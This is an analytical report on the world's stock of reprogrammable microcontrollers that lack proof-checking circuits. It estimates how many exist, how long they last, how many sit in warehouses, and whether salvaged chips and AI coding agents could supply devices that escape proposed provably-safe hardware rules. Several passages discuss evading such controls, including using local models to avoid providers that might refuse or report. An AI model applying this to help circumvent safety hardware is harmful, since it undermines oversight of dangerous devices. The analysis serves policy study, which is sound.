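# Existing microcontrollers as a chip supply outside proof-checking rules: how many there are, how long they last, and how long they could serve

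## Proof-checking hardware and the chips that already exist

A microcontroller is a small, cheap computer on one chip that runs a single device, such as a thermostat, a washing machine or a drone. Makers sell tens of billions of them a year, and practically all will run whatever program someone loads into their memory. Some AI safety researchers propose that dangerous equipment, such as a drone or a machine that makes DNA, should run only software that comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys a set rule. A chip inside the machine would check the proof. This requirement would cover new chips, but existing ones would still work, and anyone who wanted to avoid the requirement could look for them in devices, warehouses and scrap. How much this supply matters depends on how many such chips exist, how long they last and how fast people would use them up.

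### What a microcontroller does

IBM's *What is a microcontroller?* describes a chip with a processor, working memory and permanent memory that keeps the program when the power is off. The chip also has timers and converters that turn voltages into numbers. In a thermostat, a sensor produces a voltage that varies with the temperature. The converter turns the voltage into a number, the program compares the number with the setting on the dial, and an output pin switches the boiler on or off. The program repeats this for years and does little else. An overview from the engineers' association IEEE lists other standard connections, including serial links to other chips and pulsed outputs that control motors. Engineers usually write the program in C and load it through a connector on the circuit board. If nobody has locked the memory, they could reprogram the thermostat's chip to run a small pump.

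Microcontrollers are very small computers. A typical one has about 128 kilobytes of working memory and one megabyte of program storage, according to the survey *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025), and runs at tens of megahertz. The MSP430G2553 is among the cheapest parts still in production. It has 16 kilobytes of storage and 512 bytes of working memory, according to *From Compression to Deployment* (2026).

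The processor in a laptop, by contrast, depends on separate memory and support chips and runs many programs at once under an operating system. An AI accelerator, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) in data centers, performs huge numbers of arithmetic operations in parallel to train and run AI models. Advanced AI development needs a great many accelerators, and their supply chain is highly concentrated, so Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, regard them as a natural target for rules.

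### The proposal

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued for proof-checking hardware in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They assume that a sufficiently capable AI system, or a person using one, will find any weakness in a machine. But no system, however capable, can prove a false theorem. So they would require a proof before an AI system could take any action that could do serious harm.

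Their scheme has three main parts. *Proof-carrying code* is software that comes with a formal proof that it will meet a stated specification when run. A *provable contract* is a rule that secure hardware checks before a device may act. *Provably compliant hardware* is hardware governed by a provable contract, such as a lock that opens only for the correct key or a GPU that can run only proof-carrying code. A plainer name for the chip at the center of the scheme is proof-checking hardware. The scheme belongs to a wider family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI, described in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro.

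Proof-carrying code is much older than the worry about AI. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a way for the core of an operating system to accept small programs from untrusted sources. The receiver publishes a safety policy, and the sender compiles the program and attaches a proof that it follows the policy. The receiver then works out from the code what must be proved and checks that the attached proof proves it. Tampering with the code gains an attacker little, because altered code generally needs a different proof, and if the old proof still works, the altered program also follows the policy.

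In a drone, the same procedure would work roughly as follows. A regulator publishes a specification, such as never climbing above 120 meters or crossing an airport boundary. A company writes a new flight program, finds a proof, probably with the help of an AI system, and sends both to the drone. A circuit in the flight controller derives the statement that needs proving and checks the proof line by line. If every line holds, the circuit copies the program into memory and the motors can start. If a line fails, or there is no proof, the program never runs and the drone stays on the ground. The check is the same no matter who wrote the program or why. Tegmark and Omohundro do not describe the case in this detail, but they want control systems that "would not allow drones to fly without proofs of safety".

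A provable contract can also apply to each action a device attempts. The closest existing mechanism is the Airlock, a software gate for AI agents described in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026). An agent booking a trip on a budget of 2,000 euros must attach to every payment a proof that total spending stays within that budget. A payment without a valid proof does not go through.

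Such a proof covers only what someone managed to write down. The drone's program may handle its position readings correctly and still fly the drone into the airport if the readings are false, and Tegmark and Omohundro list trustworthy sensors among the problems that remain open. Critics worry more about other limits. The essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* urges extreme skepticism about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. In a comment on Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), a reader who had turned down co-authorship of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* objected that safety depends on the social and technical surroundings as well as on the device. The commenter asked what specification could stop dangerous work in a biology laboratory while allowing useful research. This is a serious difficulty for the proposal, but it changes little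 about old chips, because a chip without a checker escapes even modest rules.

### Why checking is cheap

A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is either an assumption or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. A checker confirms the lines one by one, so in a well-designed system its work grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Finding a proof is harder, because *k* symbols can form *kⁿ* strings of length *n*, and very few of them prove anything. Splitting the task greatly reduces the search. In Tegmark and Omohundro's example, two separate searches over 2ⁿ candidates replace one search over 2²ⁿ, which for *n* = 20 means about two million candidates instead of a trillion. Even so, the search takes most of the computation, and the scheme leaves it to whoever wants to run the program.

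An example from Linux shows what such a proof contains. Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel, after an automatic analysis that rejects any program it cannot show to be safe. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program that writes two blocks of data into a space of 800 bytes. The first block takes up *u* bytes. The second starts at byte *u* and is at most 800 − *u* bytes long, so it always fits. The built-in analysis rejects this safe program because it tracks the start and length of the second block separately. Each can be as large as 800, so the analysis allows for a total of 1,600. An attached proof of 33 steps, 852 bytes in all, shows that the start and length never add up to more than 800.

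Necula and Lee compared the time needed to find a proof with the time needed to check it, using a workstation with a 175-megahertz processor. For four short programs that filter network traffic, their software took about 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it could do so without human help. Checking took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds and used at most about 25 kilobytes of heap memory. Today's ordinary microcontrollers have that much memory, though the smallest do not. The filters had only 8 to 47 instructions each, and the proofs covered little more than which parts of memory the program could access, so these figures are not a reliable guide to what checking a whole flight program would require.

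The checker also has to be correct. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in an earlier checker for Linux, including proof steps it accepted without examining, and showed that forged proofs could get unsafe programs past it. Their replacement has a machine-checked proof of correctness and a guarantee that its time and memory use grow at most linearly with the size of the input. A mistake in a hardware checker would be harder to fix than one in Linux.

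Researchers have designed and simulated something close to the drone's checking circuit. *Bouncer* (McMahan, Christensen and colleagues, 2019) describes a checking unit that sits in front of a microcontroller's program memory and is the only part of the chip that can write there. The unit reads each incoming program once, along with labels that state what kind of data each function handles, and blocks any program whose labels are inconsistent. It takes up no more than 0.0079 square millimeters and needs about 60 clock cycles per instruction, so at 50 megahertz it would check a program of 7,000 instructions in under a hundredth of a second. The unit caught the errors that the researchers planted in the software of an implantable heart defibrillator.

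*Bouncer* is strong evidence against the claim that checking takes too many resources for cheap chips. However, its checking unit looks only for memory errors, type errors and jumps to places where the program should not go. A drone whose program passes these checks can still fly into an airport. The unit also works only with the unusual instruction set of its own processor, and the team left other instruction sets to future work.

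### Which machines come first

Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to the GPUs that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and the factories' supply chains. They also name drones, robots and DNA synthesizers, and they want a network of provable contracts around "every sensitive device".

They explain the breadth of the list with a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. The proposed infrastructure would check every stage: the AI that designs the virus, the GPUs that run the AI, the machine that makes the DNA, and the drone. An old microcontroller would provide a way around the checks on the DNA machine and the drone, but not those on the AI or the GPUs.

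Whether their rule would cover microcontrollers depends on which passage one reads. Their policy discussion places the duty on "all providers of sufficiently powerful hardware", and a chip with 128 kilobytes of memory is far too weak to meet that test. But the chip that steers a military drone is inside a sensitive device, however weak the chip is. A regulator concerned with machines that act in the physical world would have to judge a chip by the device it is in.

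### What a rule on new chips leaves out

Microcontrollers already in use carry out each instruction without checking for a proof, and nobody can add a proof-checking circuit to a finished chip. Some chips verify a digital signature before they start a program, a feature called secure boot, but the signature only shows who approved the program. An owner could install checking software on an old chip, but anyone who can reprogram the chip can remove it. In this report, an *unchecked chip* is any chip that will run a program without a proof of compliance, which today includes practically every chip.

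AI accelerators have a similar problem, but it largely goes away as newer chips replace old ones. Petrie and Aarne point out that manufacturers cannot build new circuits into existing accelerators. But they cite an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI which suggests that an old generation stops being useful for frontier AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches, because newer chips come to supply most of the computing power. Adding one to four years for redesign, they estimate that accelerators with built-in checks would displace the rest in 3.7 to 7.9 years. Old microcontrollers do not become obsolete in this way. Flying a small drone involves reading a motion sensor and setting the speed of four motors, which takes about as much computing as it did ten years ago, so chips that could do it then still can.

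*Provably Safe Systems* has no plan for chips already in use, although Goldhaber and Omohundro later called replacing today's insecure hardware "a much larger project" than replacing software. The paper closes with thirteen challenge problems for other researchers, and old chips would most likely come up in the last five. Those concern tamper detection, sensors, hardware that inspectors can examine for hidden flaws, networks that survive attacks, and applications. The applications include software with an expiry date and GPUs that stop without a steady supply of digital tokens. All of these work only on hardware that already does the checking.

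No government requires proof-checking hardware of this kind today. *Bouncer* is a research prototype, and Petrie and Aarne propose a research and development plan. Until a rule takes effect, every year's production adds to the number of unchecked chips.

### Stocks, flows and the steps of an estimate

Sales figures count a *flow*, the chips that leave the factories in a year. Someone who wants to build devices outside a rule draws on a *stock*, the chips that exist at a given moment. The two can differ widely. If makers shipped 10 billion chips every year and each chip stayed in use for eight years, 80 billion would be in use at any time. The stock changes from one year to the next according to a simple balance:

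stock next year = stock this year + new unchecked chips − losses − draw

Losses are the chips that fail or end up in landfill, shredders and smelters, and the *loss rate* is losses as a fraction of the stock. The *draw* is the number of chips people take each year to build new devices. If a rule worked perfectly, there would be no new unchecked chips from the day it began, and the stock could only shrink. If some new unchecked chips still got through, the stock would shrink more slowly or keep growing.

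Some chips in that stock are easier to get than others. A *stockpile* consists of unused chips that makers, distributors, manufacturers or governments hold, often in their original packaging and with known part numbers. The *installed base* consists of the chips inside devices that people use or keep in storage, so it is far more scattered. *Salvage* means taking working chips out of discarded or unused equipment, so some salvaged chips come from the installed base. Adding the installed base to future salvage would therefore count some chips twice, such as the one in an old router in someone's cupboard.

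The analyst first has to decide which chips could run a new device at all, since many have too little memory or do not accept a new program. The next steps are to count those chips and estimate how long they keep working, in use or on a shelf. Past salvage indicates how many chips people can recover in practice, and the sanctions on Russia offer a test of how well governments can keep common chips from a determined buyer. Together these give the *usable share*, the part of the stock that someone can obtain, that works and that will take a new program. The analyst needs this share before using the draw and the loss rate to calculate how many years the stock would last.

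## Which existing chips could run a new device

An old chip adds to the supply only if someone could build a working device around it. The chip has to accept a new program. It also needs enough memory and speed for the job, the right connections for the device's sensors and motors, and documentation and tools for programming it.

Most of these requirements vary by device. A chip with two kilobytes of memory can control a pump but cannot process camera images, so the number of usable chips depends on what someone wants to build. Connections matter as much as speed. A small drone's controller needs links to a motion sensor and a radio, plus four outputs that send precisely timed pulses to the motors. A chip with only eight pins has too few for this, however fast its processor is.

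Programmers need a chip's documentation because a program controls the pins, timers and converters by writing numbers to particular memory addresses, which differ between chip families. STMicroelectronics' *STM32F405xx STM32F407xx* (2026), the datasheet for a mid-range family, is 206 pages long. A chip made for a single customer may have no public documentation, which makes it nearly useless to anyone else.

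### Chips that cannot take a new program

Most current microcontrollers store the program in flash memory, which an owner can erase and rewrite. Atmel's *Atmega328p full datasheet* (2016) rates the flash of a basic 8-bit chip for 10,000 rewrites. A thermostat maker loads the program once and may update it a few times, so a chip of this kind salvaged from a thermostat has nearly all its rewrites left.

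Other chips generally cannot be reprogrammed. In some of the cheapest mass-produced goods, such as toys and remote controls, the factory builds the program into the chip's wiring, and nobody can change it afterwards. Chips with write-once memory leave the factory blank, and the device maker loads the program. That program is usually permanent because each bit can change in only one direction. A chip can still qualify if only a small part of its memory is write-once. The STM32F405, for example, has 512 bytes of write-once memory and up to a megabyte of rewritable flash.

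Device makers can also lock a chip after loading a program onto it. Some locks only keep competitors from copying the program, while others permanently block any program the device maker has not approved. The STM32N6, a recent chip from STMicroelectronics, can store the device maker's keys in one-time fuses and use them for secure boot, which checks the program's signature at startup. A new STM32N6 in a warehouse may not yet contain a device maker's keys, so it can still accept an outsider's program even if the same part in a finished product cannot. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the part number alone whether a chip could be reused.

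Shipment totals that include the chips in bank cards and SIM cards overstate the supply. These chips are microcontrollers, but they generally accept new software only from someone with the card issuer's keys, and they have so few electrical contacts that they could hardly run a machine.

Locked chips are probably becoming more common. The market research firm IoT Analytics describes hardware security, including secure boot, as a baseline requirement for connected devices, and cites the EU's Cyber Resilience Act as one reason. But chips for connected devices accounted for only $5.1 billion of the $23.2 billion spent on microcontrollers in 2024, and secure boot doesn't lock a chip until the device maker turns it on.

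### Three chips and what they can do

| Chip | Processor | Program storage | Working memory | Typical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATmega328P | 8-bit, 20 MHz | 32 KB | 2 KB | Pumps, locks, simple displays, small wheeled robots |
| STM32F405 | 32-bit, 168 MHz | Up to 1 MB | 192 KB | Small drones, precise motor control, instruments |
| STM32N6 with AI accelerator | 32-bit, 800 MHz | External memory | 4.2 MB | Recognizing objects or sounds as they occur |

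The ATmega328P's working memory holds about a page of text. The design is old and has changed little. Microchip's product page for a later version, *ATMEGA328PB*, lists the same memory and speed. The chip can still do a good deal. In *EmbedGym*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI systems write programs for four microcontrollers, and the tasks for this one included a water-level display and a two-motor robot that follows a line.

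A drone's control program repeats the same steps, from reading the sensor to setting the motors, many times a second. At 1,000 passes a second, the ATmega328P can execute at most 20,000 instructions per pass, and the STM32F405 about 210,000. The STM32F405 also has circuits for arithmetic with fractions, while the ATmega328P must use many simple instructions to do the same arithmetic. The STM32F405 has far more computing power than it needs to keep a small drone level.

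The STM32N6 can also process images, using a camera input and a built-in AI accelerator that performs 600 billion operations a second, enough for what STMicroelectronics calls real-time computer vision. A device with this chip could follow a person or vehicle in its camera's view without a network connection. But the series went on sale in December 2024, so very few of the chips now in devices can do this. The newest chips are also the most likely to have secure boot.

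### How many microcontrollers equal one AI accelerator

Rules on AI accelerators would achieve little if a warehouse of microcontrollers could do the accelerators' work. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU is a suitable comparison because it is current and sells in volume. Vera Rubin systems brought in $20 billion in one quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

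NVIDIA lists 130 trillion operations a second for the Rubin GPU in 32-bit arithmetic, which the STM32F405 can also do in hardware. If the smaller chip completes one such operation per clock cycle, it manages 168 million a second. Matching the GPU then takes:

130 × 10¹² ÷ (168 × 10⁶) ≈ 770,000 chips

AI models usually run on less precise numbers, and there the gap is wider. The GPU performs 50 quadrillion operations a second in 4-bit arithmetic. For the microcontroller, Dataweek (2025) gives a useful ceiling: the STM32N6's 600 billion operations a second are 600 times what the fastest STM32H7 can do. The STM32H7 is a quicker family than the STM32F405 and has no accelerator, so one billion operations a second is a generous figure for the STM32F405:

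50 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 10⁹ = 50 million chips

Memory gives a third figure. The GPU has 288 gigabytes, and 288 GB ÷ 192 KB = 1.5 million chips.

Fifty million chips is a small fraction of one year's sales. But 20 billion chips, all as good as the STM32F405, would match only 400 Rubin GPUs in 4-bit arithmetic, which would fill fewer than six of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks.

Even that total is misleading, because it treats a huge number of separate chips as one computer. A language model runs in layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. Suppose a 100-layer model fills the 1.5 million chips, with one byte for each of its internal numbers, and passes a list of 16,000 one-byte values from layer to layer. Each layer takes up 15,000 chips. The STM32F405's usual fast link to other chips carries 42 megabits a second, so each chip would spend 3 milliseconds receiving the list, compared with 0.4 milliseconds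 on its share of the arithmetic. Over 100 layers, this comes to a third of a second for every word, or piece of a word, that the model produces.

The delay would be longer in practice, because that estimate assumes that all 15,000 chips in a layer receive the list at once. Each chip has only three of these links, so the list would have to pass from chip to chip, and the results would have to come back the same way. The Rubin GPU can read its entire memory in 15 milliseconds and work on many users' requests during the same pass, while the microcontrollers would have to send another list over their links for each additional request.

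Sending each chip only part of the list and using the STM32F405's faster ports could speed this up, but even a high-speed USB port is 50,000 times slower than the 3 terabytes a second at which Rubin GPUs exchange data with each other. Training a model would be harder still, because the chips would also have to repeatedly share corrections to the model's internal numbers. Newer microcontrollers would reduce the number of chips needed, but their connections would still be too slow. About 83,000 STM32N6 chips could in theory match the GPU's 4-bit arithmetic, but their fastest network port carries one gigabit a second, which is 24,000 times slower than the GPU's links.

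The stock of old microcontrollers therefore matters for the control of devices, but nobody could realistically use it to train or run a large AI model.

### Chips that relay commands

A microcontroller can still carry out a large model's decisions if the model runs somewhere else. The chip sends sensor readings over a radio link, the model sends back commands such as "turn left ten degrees", and the chip converts each command into signals for the motors. Ten 20-byte commands a second come to only 200 bytes a second. Such chips routinely exchange data with servers. In several *EmbedGym* tasks, a WiFi microcontroller, the ESP32-S3, communicates with web services and a database.

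Keeping a drone level takes hundreds of corrections a second, and a network connection is too slow and unreliable for that, so the chip would do this itself. The remote model would make slower decisions, such as where to fly, and the device would lose that guidance whenever someone jammed or cut the connection.

With such a link, an old chip can be part of a much more capable system than it could run alone. An unchecked chip would carry out any command it received, so only the checks on the distant GPU would remain. A proof about the model's software would then have to cover what an unknown machine does with the model's answers, which is much harder to specify than a height limit for a drone.

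### Why different chips are not interchangeable

A thousand chips of one type are far more useful to a builder than a thousand chips of a hundred types. A compiled program is a list of numbers that only one kind of processor can execute correctly. The ATmega328P, the STM32F405 and the ESP32-S3 use three different instruction sets. Chips with the same instruction set can differ in pin layout, supply voltage, the precision of their converters and the addresses that control their timers. Each new type therefore needs its own version of the program and often its own circuit board.

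How much of a program has to change for a new chip depends on how its programmers wrote it. *Embedded Rust or C Firmware?* (2026) describes moving one industrial program to another board. One team had written it in C and another in Rust, a newer programming language. The Rust version ran on Ariel OS, an operating system for microcontrollers that hides many of the differences between chips, and it needed minimal changes, mostly to board settings. For the C version, the programmers had to create a new project for the board, copy in the portable code and then redefine the pins.

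Moving a program to a different operating system can be harder. Eight of the 12 developers interviewed for *RealEmbedBench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) described this as a recurring and difficult part of their work. The same function may interpret its inputs or report errors differently on the new system, so a translated program can look correct but work incorrectly.

### What AI coding agents change

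AI agents can now do much of this rewriting. Zhao and colleagues gave eight models 598 small tasks, such as a keypad lock, and let them write, compile and correct their programs. When the agents saw only the compiler's error messages, 99.7 percent of the programs compiled, but a fifth of those did not control the hardware correctly. The agents solved more of the tasks, 89 percent, when they could run each program on an emulator (software that imitates the chip), change the sensor readings and press virtual buttons. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 98 percent for about three cents per task.

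In one example of how this kind of testing helps, an agent wrote a program for a light sensor but set one control bit wrongly, so the ultraviolet reading was always zero. Zero is a normal reading indoors, so the program seemed to work. The agent found the mistake only after it turned on simulated ultraviolet light and the reading did not change. When the researchers loaded 60 of the agents' programs onto real boards, 59 behaved as they had in the emulator. The other used a cloned compass sensor that did not match the original's datasheet. Anyone working with salvaged parts would probably encounter more such clones.

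In the same team's tests, agents took about 30 minutes and $2 to move each task to an additional type of chip, and a person's check on a physical board took under three minutes on average. More than half of the 30 minutes went into retesting the emulator, so adapting the program alone could be quicker. A drone's flight software could take longer, because it is many times larger than the tiny program in a keypad lock.

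Other tests from 2026 are less encouraging. Huang and colleagues had six models translate programs between operating systems for small devices, and their success depended heavily on the direction of translation. The models succeeded only 17 percent of the time on average when translating from HarmonyOS to RT-Thread, both Chinese systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model across the whole benchmark, is no longer current, so these results probably understate what agents can do today.

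Someone trying to avoid a rule might not want to rely on an AI company, which could refuse the work or report it. García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, tested seven models on five control tasks, such as filling and draining a tank safely. The hosted model GPT-5.4 did best but still failed some runs. Qwen3.5-27B did best among the models that people can run on their own computers, and the researchers conclude that capable local agents are emerging. The *EmbedGym* results support this for simple chips. Muse Glimmer 30B, a model with freely available weights, solved 96 percent of the tasks on the ATmega328P when it could use the emulator, but only 51 percent on a 32-bit chip with a more complex operating system.

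Cheaper rewriting matters most for small batches, because the builder spreads the cost of adapting a program to each chip type over fewer devices. If that cost is $20,000, it adds $2 to each of 10,000 devices but $2,000 to each of ten. If an agent cuts it to $200, a batch of ten becomes affordable at $20 per device. Mixed lots of salvaged chips that were once not worth using could then enter the usable share. Someone would still have to identify the chips, make a board for each type and test the finished devices.

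## Counting the chips in devices and warehouses

Nobody keeps a register of microcontrollers, so any figure for the world's stock is an estimate. Research firms track yearly shipments but sell the details to subscribers. Yole Group's *Status of the Microcontroller Industry 2026* (2026), for example, comes with a database covering ten markets. Without a subscription, one can divide a year's total spending on microcontrollers by their average price to get the number sold that year. Multiplying that number by the years a chip typically stays in a device gives an estimate of how many are in devices. Unused chips in warehouses need a separate count.

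### Chips shipped each year

The spending figure for 2024 is the $23.2 billion from IoT Analytics, and the price comes from another firm. According to a forecast in TechInsights' *McClean Report February 2025* (2025), the average would fall by five cents to $1.01 in 2025, so it was about $1.06 in 2024. Dividing spending by price gives the number of chips:

$23.2 billion ÷ $1.06 ≈ 22 billion chips

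Using a different revenue estimate changes the chip count little. The research firm Omdia put 2024 sales at $22.4 billion, as SemiMedia reports, which works out to 21 billion chips. The average price matters more, because a difference of ten cents in either direction would change the count by about 2 billion.

TechInsights expected shipments to grow by 9 percent in 2025, to about 24 billion chips, and revenue to grow by 3.8 percent. Revenue instead fell by 0.3 percent, to $22.1 billion, according to an Omdia estimate reported in heise online's *Europe's microcontroller market leaders*. At the forecast price of $1.01 per chip, that is again about 22 billion chips. Yole Group predicts that the market's value will grow by well over 10 percent in 2026, but part of that growth comes from higher prices. Microchip (2026), which now makes the ATmega328P, raised its prices in August and September.

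MarketPublishers, which sells market reports, puts 2025 production of industrial-grade microcontrollers alone at 12,386.58 million, which is hard to believe. No market survey could support that precision. At the stated price of $0.79 each, sales would have been $9.8 billion, or 44 percent of Omdia's total for all microcontrollers. Cars account for roughly another 40 percent, so little would remain for phones, appliances, toys and bank cards.

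### Bank cards and very cheap chips

IC Insights' *Microcontroller Unit Shipments Surge but Falling Prices Sap Sales Growth* (2015) forecasts shipments of 25.4 billion for 2015, which is more than the count of 22 billion for nine years later. The forecast includes 12.9 billion chips for bank cards, transit passes and other smartcards, which do not belong in this count. Without them, the 2015 figure is 12.5 billion.

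Leaving out card chips also raises the average price. IC Insights' *MCUs Sales to Reach Record-High Annual Revenues Through 2022* (2018) forecasts 2018 sales of 30.6 billion chips worth $18.6 billion, including 18.9 billion non-card chips worth $16.4 billion. By these figures, non-card chips average about 87 cents each and card chips about 19 cents.

The share of 2024's 22 billion chips that could go into a new device depends on whether the $1.06 average price covers card chips. If it does not, prices rose by about a fifth from 87 cents in 2018, which is plausible after a severe shortage. Even then, the spending total may include card chips. Forecasts in Yole Group's *Microcontrollers Enter a New Growth Cycle as the Market Targets US$34 Billion* imply sales of about $3.3 billion for card and other secure chips in 2024. Subtracting that from the total and dividing by $1.06 leaves about 19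 billion chips.

If the $1.06 covers card chips, the average price must have risen by two thirds in three years. IC Insights' *Microcontrollers Get a Lift from Automotive After 2021 Rebound* (2022) gives an average of $0.64 for 2021, when makers shipped 30.9 billion chips of all kinds. Yole Group reports that prices peaked during the pandemic shortage and then fell only gradually, without returning to their earlier level, which would explain part of the increase. If card chips are included, cards might still take about 40 percent of the 22 billion chips, as they did in 2018, leaving only 13 billion for other devices.

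The count could also be too low. The five largest makers have about 80 percent of the market by value, according to heise online, and many smaller companies share the rest. Some of them sell very cheap parts, which add little to revenue but a lot to the number of chips. If the research firms missed $500 million worth of ten-cent chips, they missed 5 billion chips.

A reasonable estimate for chips outside cards is therefore 13 to 22 billion a year, though the true number could be higher. The calculations below use 22 billion as the main figure, because it follows most directly from published numbers, and 13 billion as the low figure.

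Forecasts of shipments are less reliable than estimates for past years. In 2015 IC Insights expected makers to ship 31.6 billion microcontrollers in 2016, but the growth rates it published in 2018 imply that they shipped about 21 billion. In 2018 it expected shipments of 43.8 billion in 2022, but by March 2022 it was forecasting only 35.8 billion for 2026.

### From yearly shipments to chips in devices

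The most exact way to estimate the installed base is to add up what is left of each year's production. If *Nₐ* is the number of chips that makers shipped *a* years ago, and *sₐ* is the fraction of them still in devices, then:

stock = *N₀s₀* + *N₁s₁* + *N₂s₂* + …

IC Insights reported yearly changes of −9, +8 and +12 percent for 2019 to 2021, so the figures for 2018 to 2020 can be calculated from its 2021 figure. The growth rates from 2018 give the figures for 2016 and 2017. The table shows how many chips would have remained at the end of 2021 if 5 percent had disappeared each year, a rate chosen only for illustration.

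| Year shipped | Chips shipped (billions) | Share left | Chips left (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 30.9 | 100% | 30.9 |
| 2020 | 27.6 | 95% | 26.2 |
| 2019 | 25.5 | 90% | 23.0 |
| 2018 | 28.1 | 86% | 24.1 |
| 2017 | 25.9 | 81% | 21.1 |
| 2016 | 21.3 | 77% | 16.5 |
| Total | 159.3 | | 141.8 |

Six years of production would have left about 142 billion chips in devices, or 85 billion excluding the roughly 40 percent that went into cards. Chips made before 2016 would add to these totals.

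The full sum needs a shipment figure and a surviving fraction for every year, and no public source has a complete set. The shortcut, for steady shipments, is to multiply one year's shipments by the mean life, which is what the surviving fractions add up to. With 22 billion chips a year and a mean life of ten years:

22 billion × 10 = 220 billion chips

That is about 27 for every person alive. The result is very sensitive to both inputs:

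| Chips shipped per year | Mean life 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 65 billion | 130 billion | 195 billion |
| 22 billion | 110 billion | 220 billion | 330 billion |

The shortcut overstates the stock when shipments have been growing, because fewer chips were shipped in earlier years. If the 22 billion excludes card chips, shipments of all other microcontrollers grew by about 6.5 percent a year from 12.5 billion in 2015. With that growth and a life of exactly ten years, adding up each year's shipments gives about 170 billion chips instead of 220 billion. This correction is smaller than the uncertainty about how long devices last.

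### How long a chip stays in its device

The ten-year lifetime is an assumption, and the right figure depends on the mix of products. People replace toys and wireless earphones after a few years, while many cars stay on the road for 15 years or more. Smart meters also have to last, and IoT Analytics mentions a wireless chip for meters and industrial sensors that can run for up to 15 years on one battery with suitable sensors. If 60 percent of chips went into products that last five years and 40 percent into products that last 15, the mean would be nine years.

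The mean lifetime has to count each chip equally, whatever its price. IC Insights estimates that cars account for over 40 percent of microcontroller revenue, but Yole Group analyst Tom Hackenberg calls them a small market in units, because their chips are expensive. If a car's chips cost three times the average, cars would use only about 13 percent of all chips. Weighting lifetimes by revenue would then give cars three times their proper influence and make the mean too long.

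Chipmakers also publish product lifetimes, but these refer to how long a part stays on sale, not how long it works. Texas Instruments typically sells a product for 10 to 15 years, and often longer, according to its *Product life cycle* (2026). A chip sold near the end of that period may only then be starting use in a device.

The installed base includes stored devices, so this calculation counts a chip's life until the owner gets rid of the device. If the average device works for ten years and is then stored for two more, the stock is 264 billion chips rather than 220 billion. This total excludes the chips in dumps and scrapyards.

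The number of connected devices provides a rough check. IoT Analytics expects more than 40 billion by 2030. Chips for connected devices make up 22 percent of spending on microcontrollers, and 22 percent of a stock of 220 billion is 48 billion. The two numbers measure different things, since a device can contain several microcontrollers and chips for connected devices may cost more than average. But they are close enough that a stock of 20 billion or a trillion looks unlikely.

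### Unused chips at makers and distributors

Chip companies usually report their stock in days, meaning how long it would last at the current rate of sales. At the end of June 2026 Microchip had $1.05 billion of inventory, enough for 175 days. Its distributors, the wholesalers that supply smaller customers, had enough for another 25. The company also makes memory and analog chips, so its figures are only a guide to microcontrollers. If all makers and distributors held as much, the total would be:

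22 billion × 200 ÷ 365 ≈ 12 billion chips

These stocks vary widely. Microchip's *MCHP Q1 2026 Earnings Call* reported that a year earlier the company had 214 days of inventory and its distributors had 29. Three months before that, the figures were 251 and 33, which would come to 17 billion chips across the industry. Microchip is now close to its preferred range of 130 to 150 days. That range, plus 25 days at distributors, would come to about 10 billion chips.

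Chipmakers keep some of this stock as *die*, bare pieces of silicon without a protective package or pins, which are of little use to anyone without packaging equipment. The finished chips are about the best supply a builder could hope for, because they are new, thousands of them are identical, and none are locked with a device maker's keys. But a handful of large companies own most of the makers' stock, so a government enforcing a rule would know where to look.

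### What device makers keep in reserve

Companies that build cars, appliances and medical equipment also keep chips, but usually far fewer. The best figures come from the global shortage of 2020 to 2022. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) summarizes more than 150 responses from chipmakers and their customers. The customers' median inventory of the hardest-to-get chips fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. These chips included microcontrollers made with older manufacturing processes.

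The median comes from only 25 chip users, according to Knight in *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels*. It also covers only the scarcest chips, so the same companies may have had plenty of others. If 40 days of stock was typical before the shortage, device makers worldwide would hold about 2.4 billion microcontrollers at today's rate of sales. Five days of stock would be 300 million.

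S&P Global Mobility, which analyzes the car industry, says that stockpiling amplified the chip shortage of 2021, but Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, said that her department's survey showed no evidence of hoarding (*U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some*, Lincoln Daily News). Both could be right, because a survey about the chips that companies could not get would reveal little about the chips they were stockpiling, and S&P Global Mobility says that panic buyers sometimes accumulate parts they do not immediately need.

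Many buyers had apparently ended up with too many chips. IoT Analytics attributes a 9 percent fall in sales of microcontrollers for connected devices in 2024 to customers using up their inventories. If those customers kept building devices at the same rate, they used about a month's worth of purchases from stock. The reduced purchases mainly hurt makers of general-purpose chips. STMicroelectronics, which had led the market in 2023, dropped to fourth place, according to Yole Group's *Microcontroller Market Monitor*.

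Microchip did not say until August 2026 that its distributors' customers had finished running down their inventories and were buying again. Liu (2026) reports in *Auto chip demand recovers, but restocking remains elusive* that carmakers and their suppliers were still buying largely for immediate needs at that point.

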